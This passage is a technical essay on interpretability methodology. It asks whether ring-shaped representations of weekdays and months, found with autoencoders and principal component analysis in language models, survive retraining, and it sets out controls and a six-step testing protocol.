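The days of the week arranged in a ring show the difficulty, although seven separate points do not form a connected surface. If the days are evenly spaced and equally frequent, 14 maps fit perfectly: seven rotations, each with or without a reflection. If Saturday and Sunday are more frequent than the other days by the same amount, only two of these maps still fit. The wrong one swaps Saturday with Sunday, Monday with Friday, and Tuesday with Thursday.

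Syrota and colleagues prove that almost any small irregularity in the data breaks such symmetries, but the method can still fail in practice when the data are nearly symmetric. On photographs of faces, it failed in 7 of 35 trials, each time matching faces to their mirror images.

Two models can encode the same images and still score poorly on Procrustes alignment, which fits a rigid map. In these experiments, for image models trained with different assumptions about how representations are distributed, a rigid map fitted to the true pairs found the right clothing image only 7% of the time. A flexible map fitted to the same pairs found it almost every time. Rigid maps did much better for models trained with the same assumptions, with success rates from 75% on clothing to more than 99% on faces.

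Syrota and colleagues tested image models and models of single-cell data, but no language models. Their assumptions also fit text poorly, because text is discrete and a middle layer may discard information about its input. Anyone with access to two language models can avoid the problem by running the same text through both.

### Does a single ring come back?

The evidence suggests that whole representations agree substantially after alignment. Even the representations of language models trained separately on different languages can be close to rotations of each other. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), one Procrustes rotation raised the rate of finding the right counterpart from 0.2% to 88.7%. More flexible maps had lower squared error but found fewer right counterparts. This is in one respect a harder test than changing only the seed, because the models also differ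 in language.

None of these studies tracks a single ring or other small manifold across retrained language models. The closest is *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which compares versions of a small model trained from four seeds. It maps tokens by their *susceptibilities*, statistics that relate each token to each attention head, and finds strikingly similar large-scale patterns across the seeds. But the comparison is largely visual, the maps are two-dimensional reductions that can distort distances, and they are built from susceptibilities rather than activations.

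There is good theoretical reason to expect some rings to reappear after retraining. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry of word-embedding models, which represent each word by one vector, and find that the predictions match the representations in large language models.

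Suppose a table of how strongly the days of the week are associated has 1 for each day with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring days and 0 for all other pairs. Apart from a constant component, its eigenvectors are waves around the week. The two slowest, a sine and a cosine, share the largest eigenvalue of these waves, 1.62, and the next pair has 0.78. A model that keeps only the slowest pair places the days on a circle. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the axes works just as well, so the training text determines the circle but the choice of axes is left to chance.

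If this mechanism is right, retraining should reproduce the shape but not the individual directions. The circle still appeared when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on a few phrases. Researchers had earlier found weekday circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which is also consistent with the prediction. But they chose which networks to examine, so these results don't show how often the circle recurs.

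Distances may be less reliable than order. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models and found that, after correcting for chance, stronger models agreed more on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that only local structure converges, but it also finds much weaker agreement on distances. Neither paper isolates the effect of a seed, but their results suggest testing whether the days on a ring keep their order before testing whether their spacing stays the same.

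The Pythia models from van der Wal and colleagues would allow a direct test. A researcher could run the same sentences through all ten networks of one size, find a weekday plane in each and compute the average position of each day. Seven points in random order around a centre have a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar in either direction. If a plane chosen in advance gave the right order in most networks, that would be strong evidence that the structure survives retraining. Finding the right order by searching 8,192 latents for the best-looking plane would not be strong evidence, because about 23 of them would show it by chance if their arrangements were random.

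To test whether the *subspace* recurs, one would fit a rotation between two networks' activations on text without weekday names, apply it to the first network's plane, and measure the principal angles between the rotated plane and the second network's own plane. If the text included weekday names, the fit could create the agreement it is meant to test. Large angles would still be ambiguous, because the rotation mainly fits high-variance directions and might misplace a low-variance plane that both networks contain.

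## When a stable structure can still mislead

If fifty autoencoders trained with different seeds all find the same ring, the ring is not an accident of one set of starting weights. But the fifty runs also share a design, a text dataset and a plotting method, and any of these could produce rings regardless of what the network being studied does. Running more seeds would not rule out these explanations, because the new runs would share the same design, data and plotting method.

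### Biases that every run shares

The surfaces of a quadratic latent are always quadrics, whatever shape the data have. For points spread evenly along the outline of a square centred on the origin, the best single quadratic latent is proportional to x₁² + x₂², the same as for a circle, and every seed should arrive at it. All runs would then agree on a round surface even though the data have four corners, which a plot of the activations would reveal.

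Fitting a curve can impose even more structure. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) fits a smooth curve, or *spline*, through the average activations for the seven weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. A closed spline through any seven points in calendar order is a loop with the days in order, so the loop alone is not evidence of circular structure in the activations. The paper also fits a curve to the model's output probabilities and compares distances along the two curves. For people's ages, which lie on an open curve, the distances had a correlation of 0.999. Much of that follows from the ordering. Two open curves can have a hundred points in the same order but unrelated gaps between them. If the standard deviation of the gaps is half their average, the distances still correlate at about 0.98.

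The effect of shared text is harder to notice. Gerasimov and colleagues trained all 96 of their GPT-2 autoencoders on identical data. If such a sample contained one legal notice 500 times, every run could learn a latent for it, even if the sample were shuffled. They also cite a 2025 paper by Cho and coauthors, who found that latents agreed better across seeds when the network itself generated the training text. Such text may match what the network represents more closely, or it may simply be less varied. Either way, agreement depends on the text as well as on the network.

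A few frequent concepts can also dominate every fit. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active thousands of times more often than others. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most often active.

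This happens because the most frequent 8% of directions in the simulation account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An autoencoder therefore gains almost nothing from learning the rarer half. Two runs could agree closely on the frequent directions and both miss the same rare ones, so high agreement does not show that the dictionary is complete.

### Curves that come from similarity alone

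Principal component analysis can produce an elegant curve merely because neighbouring data points are similar. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on a paper by Shinn about neuroscience data, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that such methods optimize for particular statistical features and that the simple picture they give can mislead.

A *random walk* shows how this happens. Let each year's activation equal the previous year's plus a step of fixed length in a new random direction. Neighbouring years are then more alike than distant ones, but the walk has no other pattern. In a space with many dimensions, the position of year t on the k-th principal component is nevertheless close to a multiple of

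cos(πkt/n)

where n is the number of years. The component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variation, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a neat parabola. Later components add faster and faster waves.

A new walk with new random steps gives the same parabola. The pattern would therefore persist across analysis seeds, and even across network seeds, as long as neighbours stay similar. The weekdays correspond to a closed walk. If seven random steps lead back to their starting point, the first two components put the days on a circle in calendar order and hold about 66% of the variation. Such a circle is a true projection of the activations, but it shows little more than that each day resembles its neighbours. This fits the explanation by Karkada and colleagues, who derive the circle from how often the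 words occur together.

The same comparison is useful for more intricate curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of the variation in six principal components. A random walk with 150 points would also twist and have about 91% of its variation in six components, so neither the twist nor the 95% is strong evidence of a specialised shape.

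The bends may still be useful to the network. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippling curve keeps nearby counts distinguishable without a separate dimension for each. Modell and colleagues add that a curve that bends through more dimensions lets the next layer compute more complicated functions of the concept with a single linear projection. A plot cannot show whether the bends serve these purposes or only reflect similarity between neighbours.

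### Good scores from random networks

A clear description does not confirm that a latent reflects something the model learned, even if every run produces such a latent. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In some copies they redrew every weight, keeping the mean and variance of each original matrix. In others they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, and redrew the rest.

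A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. The same model then read texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the explanation, whether the latent had fired on those tokens. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, though on the smallest models the random networks scored noticeably worse. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding.

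A likely explanation for the control result is that a random network still gives each occurrence of "Tuesday" a similar activation. An autoencoder can then learn a latent for the word, and "fires on Tuesday" describes that latent accurately. More generally, if an input is a sparse sum x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W, trained or random, gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum with the same coefficients and new directions.

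Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that the scores missed. In later layers, latents from the trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens, while those from the random networks still fired on only one or a few. They conclude that a high average score cannot establish that autoencoders learn something from trained networks, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them. Recurrence across seeds is more informative here, since it fell sharply on a random GPT-2.

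Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained sparse autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting atoms throughout training.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random encoder directions, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* may change its atoms, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

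The soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained autoencoder. With about 160 active latents, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained one, and its automatic explanations scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, it matched or beat the fully trained autoencoder.

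However, "soft-frozen" decoders can still learn substantially. A cosine of 0.8 lets an atom turn by 37°, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance. They scored about 0.6 on the editing test, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. The results cast more doubt on *sparse probing*, which looks for the single latent that best predicts a concept such as sentiment. On this test, the frozen decoder with 225 active latents matched full training at 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a concept by luck.

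The soft-frozen limit also shows why runs should not share starting weights. If two runs start from the same atom and both rotate it by 37°, but in unrelated directions, the two resulting atoms still have a cosine similarity of 0.64. That is close to the usual threshold for a match, even though the runs have learned nothing in common.

### Moving along the structure and off it

Testing whether a network uses a structure requires changing the activation and observing the output. A good test moves the activation along the proposed manifold and, in a separate trial, off it by a similar amount. If the network uses the position on the manifold, moving along it should change the output from one sensible answer to the next, while moving off it should have little effect or produce answers the network would not normally give.

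Wurgaft and colleagues ran such a test on questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" They replaced the activation at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B with 50 successive points between the average activations for two answers, following either the fitted curve or a straight line. At each point they measured how far the output probabilities were from the curve of the model's ordinary outputs, then added up the distances along the path. A lower total means more natural outputs.

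| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability shifted from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes shifted to unrelated words.

The comparison favours the curve in two ways. Between Monday and Thursday, the curve passes through the average Tuesday and Wednesday activations, so the model would answer Tuesday and then Wednesday even if the days were seven unconnected states, as Gupta and colleagues argue they are. The straight line also weakens the signal, because on an ideal circle the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves. A stricter control would use a path that leaves the ring without moving closer to its centre, or a smooth curve through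 the days in a shuffled order.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is better evidence, because the path did not have to pass through the averages. But the search was confined to 32 principal components from the space in which they had fitted the curve, and the R² leaves out directions in which the curve hardly extends.

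*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies a concept with real intermediate values, the mean of a normal distribution. Llama-3.2-1B was given long lists of numbers drawn from such a distribution, and its predictions for the next number came to have roughly the same mean and spread as the distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line from 300 towards 700 shifted the predicted mean to 500 but greatly widened the spread. Moving it along the curve kept the spread near its original value of 100. Because the edits were not meant to change the spread, a change in it is a useful sign that an edit has left the manifold. The evidence consists mainly of plots for this one numerical task.

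Other controls test whether the effect is specific. Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count subspace from an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same dimension. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Then, in a line of 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. Making this change within six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This is strong evidence that the model uses the subspace, but it does not test whether the curve itself matters, because every inserted point lay on it.

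Random directions are also a useful control for claims about linear structure. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 held-out questions, while random and orthogonal directions had no significant effect. Although the title refers to a manifold, this experiment tested a linear direction.

A network's visible geometry can also get sharper as its performance improves, even though the geometry is not enough to explain the improvement. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, studied questions such as "What month is four months after June?" in Llama-3.1-8B. The model treats these partly as ordinary addition, 6 + 4 = 10, and represents the numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. It answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions correctly. Training a small add-on to the network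 on the right answers raised accuracy to 71.9% and made the circles cleaner. Training an add-on only to move the activations towards ideal circles, with no reward for right answers, raised it to 73.3%.

Todd and colleagues then copied the cleaner circles into the original model, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. Accuracy rose only to 37.3%, no better than after copying a random subspace of the same size. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the geometry had therefore changed something outside the circles that mattered more for accuracy. Cleaning up the circles is not sufficient, but they may still be necessary, which removing them would test.

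### A protocol, worked through for the months

Suppose an analyst sees the twelve months arranged in a ring in one plot from a bilinear autoencoder. Months are a better test case than weekdays because twelve points placed around a ring at random would match calendar order, in either direction, only about once in 20 million arrangements. Starting with a network that already has retrained copies, such as Pythia-410M, also saves work. The analyst can then follow six steps.

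1. *Fix the claim.* Before running anything else, the analyst writes down whether the claim concerns a latent, a subspace or a shape, and which result would refute it. Here the claim is about shape: in some plane, the average positions of the months follow the calendar around a centre. This step prevents the analyst from concluding that a ring recurs when only its plane does, or from switching to whichever measure gives the best result.

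2. *Vary the analysis seed.* The analyst trains twenty more autoencoders on the same text and applies the same rule for choosing a plane in each. If the ring returns in all twenty, its true rate of return is probably above 86%. Five successes out of five would leave a rate as low as 55% plausible. A high rate excludes the conclusion that one lucky set of starting weights reveals a feature of the network.

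3. *Vary the data sample.* New runs should use different documents, since a reshuffle keeps any peculiarities of the old ones. Ghosh and colleagues went further and compared randomly drawn training samples with samples chosen by another rule. The sentences used for the plot matter too. In a list such as "January, February, March", the activation at "March" also reflects the months before it, so each test sentence should name only one month. If the ring survives, the analyst can reject the possibility that it belongs to one collection of text.

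4. *Compare with chance and with a random network.* The analyst repeats the whole search, including the choice of plane, on noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. For any claim about the exact curve, closed random walks are the fairer baseline. Two random networks are useful, one with every weight redrawn and one that keeps the trained embeddings. If the ring appears in the second network, it was already present in the embeddings, and the later layers need not have computed it. These comparisons guard against mistaking a product of the method, of token identity or of simple similarity for something the layer has learned.

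5. *Intervene.* The task must be one that the network can do. Month arithmetic is probably too hard for a model of this size, but continuing a list of months may not be. The analyst moves the activation around the ring and compares the effect with equally large moves off the ring, moves in random planes and a path through the months in shuffled order. Unrelated predictions should stay the same. Without this step, one could conclude that the network uses a structure that it merely contains. Removing the plane and copying it into another activation answer different questions, about whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient.

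6. *Vary the network seed.* Finally, the analyst repeats the search in the other Pythia-410M networks, with several analysis seeds for each. Otherwise a failed search could be the autoencoder's fault. This step excludes the conclusion that a ring in one trained network is a general result of its architecture and training text.
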